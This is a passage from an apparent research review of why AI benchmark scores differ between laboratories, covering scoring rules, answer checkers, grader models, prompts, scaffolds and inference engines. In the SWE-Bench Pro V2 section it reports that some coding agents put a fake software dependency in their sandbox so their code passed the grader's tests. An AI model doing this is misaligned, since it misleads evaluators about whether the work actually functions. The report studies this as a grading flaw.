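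Neither check covers hardware, the inference engine or the provider, although the choice of provider can change a score considerably. EveryEvalEver has a field for the platform that served the model, but it is almost always blank or marked unknown. Even when each of the database's 31 reporting formats is counted equally, the field is filled in only 27% of the time on average. We therefore can't use these data to determine how often hardware causes disagreement, and the lack of known hardware cases in them is not evidence that hardware is unimportant.

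Saved outputs make it much easier to find the cause of a disagreement. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared their results with the official records, question by question. On one benchmark, the two runs had no questions in common, because the order of the data had changed and the same recipe selected different examples. On another, the official records for Pythia, an open model, contained empty responses that scored zero, while the local run produced text and scored slightly higher. Batzner and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model was served. On a third, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with random sampling. Some smaller differences remained unexplained.

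### LLaMA's score on MMLU

The dispute over LLaMA's MMLU scores began in 2023 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ranked openly available models. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there than in Meta's paper. *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, an early forum post, attributed the gap to how the leaderboard's harness split text into tokens. It estimated that a later version of the harness would raise LLaMA models' scores by about five points on average, which would still leave most of the gap for the largest model.

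Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes the investigation that followed. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted code from MMLU's creators. Hugging Face ran both implementations and HELM's on the same models. All three gave each model five worked examples, but their prompts differed slightly. EleutherAI's left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options.

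They also had different ways of deciding which option the model had chosen:

- **Original code:** It compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and took the highest. A model could get the question right even if it would really have written some other word.
- **HELM:** The model had to produce the correct letter as text, so another word counted as wrong.
- **EleutherAI's harness:** It compared the probabilities of the full answers, each made up of a letter and the text of the option.

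To calculate the probability of a full answer, the harness adds up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

log P(answer) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(tₙ)

Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. An answer's total is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never positive, so longer answers tend to get lower totals unless the harness divides by the number of tokens. A model that can answer the question correctly may therefore give the right answer, C, a lower total than another option with shorter or more predictable wording.

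The scores, in per cent, included:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

EleutherAI's harness ranked Falcon 40B above LLaMA 65B, while the other two implementations ranked it below. The harness scored LLaMA 65B 14.8 points lower than the original code did, and Falcon 7B 9.6 points higher. Because these differences ran in opposite directions, applying the same correction to every model could not have made the leaderboard match Meta's paper.

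Hugging Face reproduced the gap itself with public weights, so a difference between Meta's hardware and the leaderboard's isn't needed to explain it. The cause was the analysis pipeline in the broad sense, but it is harder to say how much came from scoring in the narrow sense, because Hugging Face did not test the prompts and the scoring rules separately. Saved answer letters would not have been enough to apply EleutherAI's rule, which uses the probabilities of the full answers and so requires running the model. Contributors later changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard.

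Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) shows that similar gaps persisted. In one example, a Gemini model scored 71.8% in Google's paper and 65.22% in an outside test, although both used five worked examples. Many developers had not published enough about their prompts for outsiders to recreate them.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. OpenAI released the model in April 2025. Epoch AI published its own result on April 18, a score of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

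OpenAI had said that its figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computation on each problem. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the version behind that figure probably also had more computing power than the one OpenAI released. The two laboratories may therefore have tested different versions of the model, which a round robin would have prevented.

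Epoch AI suggested three possible explanations: a stronger scaffold at OpenAI, more computation, or a different set of problems. OpenAI's result was for 180 problems and Epoch AI's was for 290. The different problems can't explain the whole gap if the larger set contained the smaller one. A model that solved 25% of the 180 problems solved 45, so it would score 15.5% on the 290 even if it failed every additional problem. In that case, at least five of the gap's 15 percentage points must have another cause, such as the scaffold, the amount of computation, the model version or chance.

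Nobody outside OpenAI could separate these causes without its settings and outputs. Epoch AI had the same problem with an earlier model, o3-mini. In a comment quoted in the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, it said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

The two organisations also had unequal access to the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to their statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a 50-question holdout set. Comparing scores on the holdout set with scores on the other problems would help show whether this access affected the results.

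A low independent score can also come from a weak set-up at the independent laboratory. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 and retested key models, whose scores rose significantly. A developer's score that was higher than Epoch AI's score from before the upgrade could therefore have been a fair measure of its model's ability. Epoch AI made the three upgrades together, so the higher scores don't show which one mattered most.

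Laboratories have also used different subsets of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, because some tasks did not run reliably on their machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI uses 484. Leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch AI omits could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Machines can affect scores more in other cases, as Anthropic found when its Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official leaderboard.

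### Agreement on GPQA-Diamond

Developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond are much closer to independent ones. Epoch AI compared its own results with published scores for one leading model from each of eight developers:

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 ± 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 ± 3.2 | −0.2 |
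| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 ± 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 ± 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 ± 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 ± 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 ± 2.7 | −2.7 |

The average absolute gap is 1.4 points, and no gap reaches Reuel and colleagues' threshold. Epoch AI divided each difference by its standard error and found no significant disagreement. This test would only detect gaps of about four to six points or more, whereas comparing results question by question could reveal smaller ones.

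Six of the seven developers' scores are higher than Epoch AI's (Mistral's comes from an outside evaluator the company endorsed). If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. A developer could raise its score by running each question many times and taking the most common answer, but Epoch AI found no evidence of this.

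Choosing only each developer's best model left out at least one clear mismatch. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of three points. Epoch AI believes that different settings caused the gap but could not identify them, because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature.

GPQA-Diamond is probably an unusually easy benchmark to agree on. It needs no scaffold or sandbox, and the strongest models have nearly reached the maximum score. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Another laboratory's score for that model could be at most 3.7 points higher, and a score five points lower would require more than twice as many recorded errors.

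## How much do scoring, prompts and agent scaffolds change a score?

Published scores rarely come with enough detail to explain why they differ, but researchers can change one part of an evaluation at a time and measure the effect. Rescoring saved outputs isolates the effect of scoring exactly. Testing prompts, temperatures or scaffolds requires new outputs, so the measured effect also includes variation between repeated runs.

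### Finding the answer in the text

Two reasonable search patterns can return different answers from the same text. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) gives the example of an output containing "Candidate 1's answer is 50, let me check... final answer 42". A pattern that takes the first answer returns 50, and one that takes the last returns 42. If 42 is correct, two laboratories using these different patterns would score the same output differently.

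Verma measured how much this can matter by saving one set of Qwen3-8B's outputs on GSM8K and applying three extraction rules to it:

| Extraction rule | Correct answers out of 1,319 | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37 |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87 |
| Number after a phrase such as "answer is" or an equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59 |

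The third rule often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation. Scoring accounts for the whole 35.8-point spread, but most of it comes from that rule, since the other two differ by only 2.5 points.

The audit of cybersecurity benchmarks by Berriche and colleagues also found mostly small effects and a few very large ones. RedSage-Bench reports several metrics for the same outputs without saying which is the main one. Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% when its response had to match the answer exactly and 80.0% when its response only had to begin with the answer. Across the eight affected models, the median gap between extractors was 1.3 points.

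A parser can also follow a different rule from the one in the prompt. In one task from CTI-Bench, another of the audited benchmarks, the prompt instructs the model to put a code for a vulnerability's severity on the last line, but the benchmark's parser takes the last such code anywhere in the response. The two rules gave different results for 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them found a code.

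Parsers fail more often on some models than on others, so they can change the gap between models as well as their scores. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a search pattern found no answer 1.3% of the time for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and 47.4% of the time for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

Some of those failures occur because the response contains no answer. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) extended its parser to accept answers outside the required box. The researchers inspected 160 of the remaining failures and found no valid final answers. Rescoring left the model rankings nearly unchanged, so a better parser does not always change the conclusions.

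### Checking whether two mathematical answers are equal

After a harness extracts a mathematical answer, it must check whether the answer equals the reference. A simple text comparison fails on trivial differences. *TinyV* (2025) lists cases where a rule-based checker can reject a correct answer, such as "f(x)=2x" when the reference has spaces around the equals sign, or an interval that ends in ∞ when the reference has +∞.

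According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the checkers that developers use in training, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct. But these checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and 35% to 58% on general science questions.

If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, the reported score is simply:

reported score = true score × share of correct answers accepted

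Suppose one laboratory's checker accepts 86% of correct answers and another's accepts 93%. A model that solves 90% of the problems would score 77.4% at the first laboratory and 83.7% at the second, a gap of 6.3 points. For a model that solves 30%, the gap would be only 2.1 points. A stricter checker therefore lowers the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones, at least if both write their answers in similar forms.

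The same checker can also perform differently on different problems. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that one widely used checker accepted 95% of correct answers on one dataset and 86% on another.

Naming the checker may not be enough to reproduce a score, because its settings matter too. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested checkers on pairs of answers known to be equivalent, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. These pairs were designed to expose weaknesses, so ordinary scores would differ by far less. *Checking the Checkers* reports that answer extraction alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

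Checkers also occasionally accept wrong answers. One checker in the same review accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) introduced a better checker and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted to the company's leaderboard. Keeping the old scores for some models would have mixed results from two checkers in one ranking.

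### Using a second model as the grader

Open-ended answers are too varied to grade with search patterns, so many laboratories have a second model grade them. For straightforward cases, the choice of grader makes little difference. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of grading model, prompt and rating scale on responses whose correctness was known. The combinations ranged in accuracy from 92.7% to 98.3%. Changing only the grading model changed accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average.

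Ambiguous answers are much harder to grade consistently. Two graders that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of the ambiguous items. Scores will therefore depend much more on the grader in a benchmark with many borderline answers than in one with short factual answers.

Rankings can stay nearly the same despite such disagreements. For *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of how well models advise students with challenging behaviour, researchers had Gemini, GPT and Claude models each grade the same responses from 11 models. Agreement on individual cases, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 to 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The rankings from any two graders had correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. However, a rank correlation doesn't change when all scores shift equally, so a laboratory with a stricter grader could report lower scores for every model and still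 produce the same ranking.

Replacing a grader with a newer one also changes the measurement and does not always improve it. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the candidate responses fixed and tried successively larger Qwen3 models as graders. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a reliable improvement. Successive releases of MiniMax's models gave none. The researchers also found that asking the same grader several times adds little when its errors are correlated.

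### When averages hide changed grades

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested whether a grader's procedure matters as much as the choice of model. The test used 378 submissions from nine scripted games in an AI-refereed exercise based on wargaming. In each submission, a player proposed an action and stated its odds of success. An AI judge then set a difficulty, and a die roll decided whether the action passed. Epstein kept the submissions and die rolls fixed and changed how the judge worked.

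Under the "Semi-Rigid" method, the judge started from a difficulty calculated using the rulebook and could adjust it. Under the "Free" method, the judge set the difficulty itself. Epstein also compared two judge models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two ways of calling Opus 5 (which the paper calls the "harness"), through a plain API request or inside an agent session.

Epstein split the variance in the chance of success that each ruling implied, using two separate comparisons:

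| Source of variance | Method and way of calling Opus 5 (%) | Method and judge model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 29.7 | 34.0 |
| Method | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Way of calling the judge | 0.8 | not varied |
| Judge model | not varied | 1.0 |
| Interaction between the two factors | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Residual | 65.3 | 59.2 |

The grading method's share of the variation depends on the comparison, so neither 4.2% nor 0.2% is a general estimate of how much grading procedures matter. The large residuals mean that most of the variation came from rulings on particular submissions that none of these factors predicted.

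Epstein warns that variance shares based on averages can hide an interaction. The average can stay the same if some submissions become easier and others harder. In the first comparison, the interaction accounted for 0.0% of the variance, but calling the judge differently changed 5.0% of the pass-or-fail outcomes under Semi-Rigid and 14.6% under Free.

However, inconsistency in the judge, Opus 5, could explain why the way of calling it seemed to matter more under Free. When it judged the same submissions again with nothing deliberately changed, 2.9% of outcomes changed under Semi-Rigid and 15.9% under Free.

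A panel of four judge models changed 40 of the outcomes reached under the rulebook alone, 24 from fail to pass and 16 from pass to fail. Because most of these changes offset each other, the number of submissions that passed rose only from 271 to 279.

The percentages come from scripted game moves for which no correct ruling existed, so they may not apply to ordinary AI benchmarks. For those, laboratories can grade saved outputs more than once and check whether two graders' grades differ from each other more than each grader's own repeated grades do.

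### Test suites that change the grade

Coding benchmarks grade a model's patch, its set of changes to the code, by running hidden tests, so the result depends on how the grading program applies those tests. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a benchmark of long software tasks. They found 44 runs in which the agent had edited a file that the tests also needed to change. The old grader could not install its tests in these runs and counted them as failures. After the repair, no runs failed for this reason, and the same patch could go from fail to pass.

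Another repair turned passes into failures. The old grader ran inside the sandbox the agent had just used. Some agents that couldn't download a software dependency had put a fake one there instead. Their code passed in that sandbox but failed when the new grader applied the patch in a clean container.

Some hidden tests contain errors that a laboratory can't avoid by running them carefully. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Some of these tasks have tests that require details missing from the instructions, so working solutions fail.

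### Failed runs and excluded tasks

After grading, a laboratory still has to decide how to count missing answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes responses from its accuracy figure if no answer could be extracted. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard instead counts unattempted tasks as unsolved.

Berriche and colleagues found an extreme example on a CTI-Bench task that excludes unreadable answers from scoring. Gemma 4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. Its score was 100.0% with unreadable answers excluded and 0.2% with them counted as wrong.

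Excluding whole tasks usually has a smaller effect. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for o3 and o4-mini, and later did the same for GPT-5. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

Faulty result files can cause larger errors. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) compared the task-by-task results of 41 SWE-bench Verified runs with the scores their submitters had reported, and found two clearly broken files. One came from a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6%, but it marked every task as unsolved. Including both files in the analysis would have made some models and scaffolds falsely appear to work very badly together.

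### Prompts and worked examples

Epoch AI tested different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond and found scores from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant. By the binomial formula, a score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3.0 points, so two scores would have to differ by about eight points to be clearly different. The test therefore rules out a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one of, say, four points.

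Epoch AI considers prompts less important than they used to be, at least for reasoning models on simple benchmarks. Verma found a large effect when testing Qwen3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five worked examples in five different orders. The scores were 35.8%, 48.0%, 51.0%, 68.9% and 69.8%, and the original order gave the lowest. Reordering the examples is unlikely to change how much the model knows by 34 points, so it probably affected how the model gave its answers.

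Prompts can change scores a lot because the parser requires a certain format. In one AthenaBench task, the parser reads only the last line of the response. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning may lead the model to name the right attack techniques earlier and leave them out of the last line. Berriche and colleagues compared three prompt styles on this task. The gap between a model's scores with its best and worst styles had a median of 7 points and a maximum of 40.

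Another benchmark, CyberMetric, gives models an answer template that contains a literal placeholder. Four of the ten models mishandled it. For example, Gemma 4 copied the placeholder instead of replacing it with an answer, and two models mostly returned nothing. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed the placeholder. As with a low token limit, a run setting caused the failures, although they looked like parsing faults.

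Verma also compared ways of choosing a multiple-choice answer, which can involve both the prompt and the scoring. Three combinations of compatible prompts and scoring methods gave the same model scores of 75.2% to 77.2%. A fourth compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of the response, but the prompt format did not reliably put the letter there. The model then scored 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A similar mismatch lowered a Llama model's score by 12.6 points and a Mistral model's by only 1.6, so no fixed correction would work for all models.

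### Temperature, token limits and evaluation frameworks

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed temperature experiment. It tested nine small reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature changed a model's average score by up to 15 percentage points, and higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable results. Varying top_p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, changed scores by up to 8 points.

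One of the sets, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points. To reduce the noise, the researchers averaged ten runs of it at each temperature. One model's scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.5 points. Eleven such averages would typically span about five points by chance. Most of a 15-point range is therefore probably real, but two laboratories that each ran AIME'24 once could differ by ten points even at the same temperature.

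Temperature does not always affect scores in the same direction. In the safety institutes' agent tests, a higher temperature lowered one model's score and hardly affected the other's. Berriche and colleagues found that Primus-Merged's score on CyberMetric differed by 40 points between the sampling settings in the benchmark's paper and those in its released script. A laboratory that followed the paper and one that ran the script could both say they had used the official method.

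Token limits affect scores until nearly all the answers fit. When Verma raised the limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, only seven of the 1,319 final answers changed, and none went from wrong to right. But with the model's reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used up all the tokens and the model scored 8.4%. A limit that is more than enough for one model may therefore be far too low for another.

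Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran two models in two evaluation frameworks, lighteval and evalchemy, using the same hardware and sampling settings. They describe the resulting differences as generally 1 to 2 points. Their two published comparisons do not quite match this description:

| Model | lighteval (%) | evalchemy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 26.6 | 26.6 | 0.0 |
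| S1.1-7B | 22.2 | 17.7 | 4.5 |

Each score is an average of three runs on the 30 AIME'24 problems, so the 4.5-point gap is four correct answers out of 90. In another experiment in the study, S1.1-7B had a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs. With that much variation, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.6 points, so chance could explain the gap. Even a clear difference would not have shown whether settings or scoring caused it, because frameworks can differ in their prompts, inference engines and answer extraction.

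### Scaffolds

For agents, Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important part of the benchmark set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar gap on SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues tested three newer models with public weights in three scaffolds on the 642 repaired tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, provides only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, also provide tools for searching and editing files.

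| Model | mini-swe-agent (%) | Pi (%) | OpenCode (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

Two of the models scored almost the same in every scaffold, but their scores were near 100%, which can hide a scaffold's effect. The differences were larger on 51 especially hard tasks. Kimi K3 solved 41 of them in its worst scaffold and 45 in the other two, a gap of 7.8 points. Inkling solved between 21 and 32, a gap of 21.6 points. GLM-5.3's results differed by only one task. The scaffold may therefore matter less for some strong models.

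According to Dan and colleagues, the task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and the particular combination of model and scaffold for 0.36%. The average scores of the three scaffolds were 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2%. A scaffold share of 0.29% can correspond to a three-point difference in the final score because it is a share of the variance in individual passes and failures, most of which averages out over 642 tasks.

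It is more useful to consider only the variance between the nine scores in the table. On that basis, the model accounts for about 80%, the scaffold for 9% and the combination for 11%. Bulut obtained similar shares from public leaderboards with a statistical method that separates an agent's ability from the difficulty of the tasks:

| Leaderboard data | Model (%) | Scaffold (%) | Combination (%) |
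|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping runs | 81 | 14 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 88 | 8 | 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, overlapping runs | 91 | 5 | 4 |

The overlapping runs are more reliable because every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has at least two models. In the full SWE-bench data, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the method can't properly separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Even in the overlapping runs, the scaffold's share is uncertain, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The share assigned to the combination of model and scaffold also includes chance and differences between versions of the same scaffold.

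Differences between models account for a large share of the variation in scores, but that doesn't make the disagreement small when two laboratories test the same model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scaffold and combination effects together have a standard deviation of about 0.57 on the log-odds scale. For a task that an agent would solve half of the time, an increase of one standard deviation raises the chance of success to about 64%.

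Other experiments suggest that smaller scaffold effects are hard to distinguish from chance. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, and only the largest was statistically clear. The scaffolds differed far more in token use, with some using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. If a laboratory set a tight token limit, the scaffolds that use more tokens could score lower.

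*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four scaffolds on 15 tasks from tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service. GPT-4o's score varied by up to 27 points (four tasks) between scaffolds. Noise in a single trial was about 13 points (two tasks), so part of that difference may have been luck.

### Is a different scaffold a different test?

The score differences in these scaffold experiments are arguably not measurement error. A model in Claude Code has different tools and instructions from the same model in a minimal scaffold, so both scores can be correct, as with the institutes' different prompts on SQuAD 2.0. Dan and colleagues take this view in their main results, which list each combination of model, reasoning effort and scaffold as a separate system. Epoch AI similarly recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and testing leading products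 to find out what the best systems can do.

Published scores usually come with only the names of the model and the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues point out that people use the same number to compare models, track progress in the field and choose an agent. Someone who sees scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro could mistake a change of scaffold for an improvement in the model. In the leaderboard data that Bulut analysed, 34 of the 166 SWE-bench runs had no disclosed model.

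The two positions are compatible if laboratories specify what they are measuring. When a benchmark does not specify a scaffold and both laboratories name theirs, a difference between their scores is useful information about the scaffolds. When a benchmark is supposed to fix a setting but its paper and code differ, as with CyberMetric, the laboratories are trying to measure the same thing and the difference is a fault in the method. In both cases the difference comes from a run setting, which belongs to the analysis pipeline only in the broad sense.

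The objection is much weaker for scoring. A laboratory could defend a strict parser as a test of whether the model follows formatting instructions, but Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was meant to test this. Primus-Merged's score of 0.3% on RedSage-Bench is therefore not an equally good measure of its cybersecurity knowledge. A laboratory that cares about formatting can report the share of badly formatted answers separately.

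## How much does the software that serves the model change a score?

Two laboratories that use the same prompt, settings and scoring program can still get different outputs if they run the model with different serving software. This software, called an inference engine, runs the model and also converts the prompt into tokens and the output tokens back into text.

The serving software, or engine, is separate from both the analysis and the hardware, but it is easy to confuse with either. It is separate from the analysis because the laboratory usually neither writes it nor sees what it does to a request, and from the hardware because engines and accelerators can be paired in many combinations. If an engine adds an extra token to a prompt, the low score looks like the result of a bad prompt. If it adds up numbers in a different order, the change in score looks like a quirk of the processor.

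### Five engines on one processor

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed the engine and kept the rest of the evaluation fixed. They tested five engines that laboratories can run themselves (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) and used Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. With the model Qwen3 30B, the engines generated text about 8 to 11 times as fast as the reference, which gives laboratories a good reason to use them.

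The experiment covered five models with public weights, from 4 to 30 billion parameters, and four benchmarks. Every run used one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, 16-bit numbers and temperature 0, and handled one request at a time. Pape and colleagues built the finished prompts outside the engines, so that each engine would receive the same text, and repeated each set-up with 12 random seeds. The table gives the gap in points between the highest and lowest of the six scores:

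| Model | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K | SimpleQA Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.6 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The median gap is 3.3 points, far below the 16.6-point gap. Eight of the 20 gaps are below 1.5 points. Only three are above six points, and two of those are for the DeepSeek model.

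The gaps on GPQA-Diamond are hard to interpret. Most engines gave exactly the same score with all 12 seeds, so the repeatability spread is almost zero, and ISO's formulas would count nearly the whole gap as a difference between laboratories. But switching to an engine that rounds slightly differently may be much like running the same model again. If such runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst of six would typically be 3.8 points apart, even if no engine was better than another. Pape and colleagues found no engine that was reliably best. The reference had the best average rank, but it was the sole winner in only seven of the 20 comparisons.

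In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as with the reference. The exception was on GPQA-Diamond, where the DeepSeek model scored half a point higher than Qwen3 4B with LMDeploy but 2.5 points lower with the reference.

Individual answers changed more than the scores. On Ollama, the DeepSeek model's final answer differed from the reference's on 27% of the GSM8K questions. The gaps on GSM8K were about the same size at temperature 0.7 and on a second type of graphics processor. The experiment provides little evidence about much larger models or servers that handle many requests at once.

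### Hidden defaults

Two engine defaults explain most of the largest gaps. Some models expect a start token, which marks the beginning of the text. Ollama added a second start token to prompts that already had one, and LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Removing the extra token raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score on Ollama by 8.3 points. The DeepSeek model's score rose by 7.4 points on Ollama and 4.7 on LMDeploy.

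Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to choose tokens that have appeared recently. This can stop a model from repeating itself, but it can also cause arithmetic errors, because a written-out calculation has to repeat its numbers and the penalty makes the correct number less likely. Switching it off raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.7 points and Llama's by 1.7.

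These figures come from changing one default at a time, and they can't simply be added together. The two corrections for the DeepSeek model on Ollama total 19.0 points, but the gap was only 16.6, so their effects probably overlap. The effect of the defaults is clearer on the other engines, where the DeepSeek model's GSM8K scores all fall between 78.2% and 78.5% once LMDeploy's extra token is removed.

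A repetition penalty is normally a run setting that a laboratory can set explicitly. Here the engine supplied the value, so a laboratory that never checked it would not know that its settings differed from anyone else's.

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, compared the effects of default settings and of the software itself. They ran three small models in five frameworks on six benchmarks, using several groups of settings. The default token limits alone would make many comparisons meaningless, because vLLM stopped after 16 new tokens and the Hugging Face tools after 20, while Ollama had no limit. The variance between frameworks was 0.00074 with matched settings at temperature 0 and 0.00190 with each framework's defaults. They therefore attribute about 39% of the variance under default settings to the framework and the other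 61% to random sampling and the defaults.

The 39% includes the effects of prompt handling as well as arithmetic. LangChain, one of the frameworks, used the same copy of the model as the reference, but its scores for the Llama model differed by 4.9 points on average because it handled prompts differently.

Some of the 39% may also come from a difference in default settings. vLLM nearly matched the reference for the Llama and Gemma models but differed by 2.5 points on average for the Qwen model. Masoudian and colleagues attribute Qwen's difference to vLLM's arithmetic. However, Qwen is the only one of the three models for which the reference has a default repetition penalty of 1.1 and vLLM has none. The published settings for the temperature-0 runs don't list the penalty. If it stayed on, it could explain why Qwen's scores differed more than the other models' scores.

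### From a rounding error to a different answer

Even with matching prompts and defaults, engines can add up the same numbers in different orders. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format. The numbers to add are 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078, so anything in between rounds to the nearer of the two:

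| Order | First addition | Second addition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small numbers first | 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043 | 0.0043 + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds up | 1.0078 |
| 1 before the second small number | 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1 | 1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which rounds down | 1 |

An engine performs a huge number of such additions to score the possible next tokens. At temperature 0 it picks the token with the highest score, so a rounding difference changes the choice only if the top two scores are close. Yuan and colleagues show two runs that produced the same text until they reached such a point. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the two runs continued with different words.

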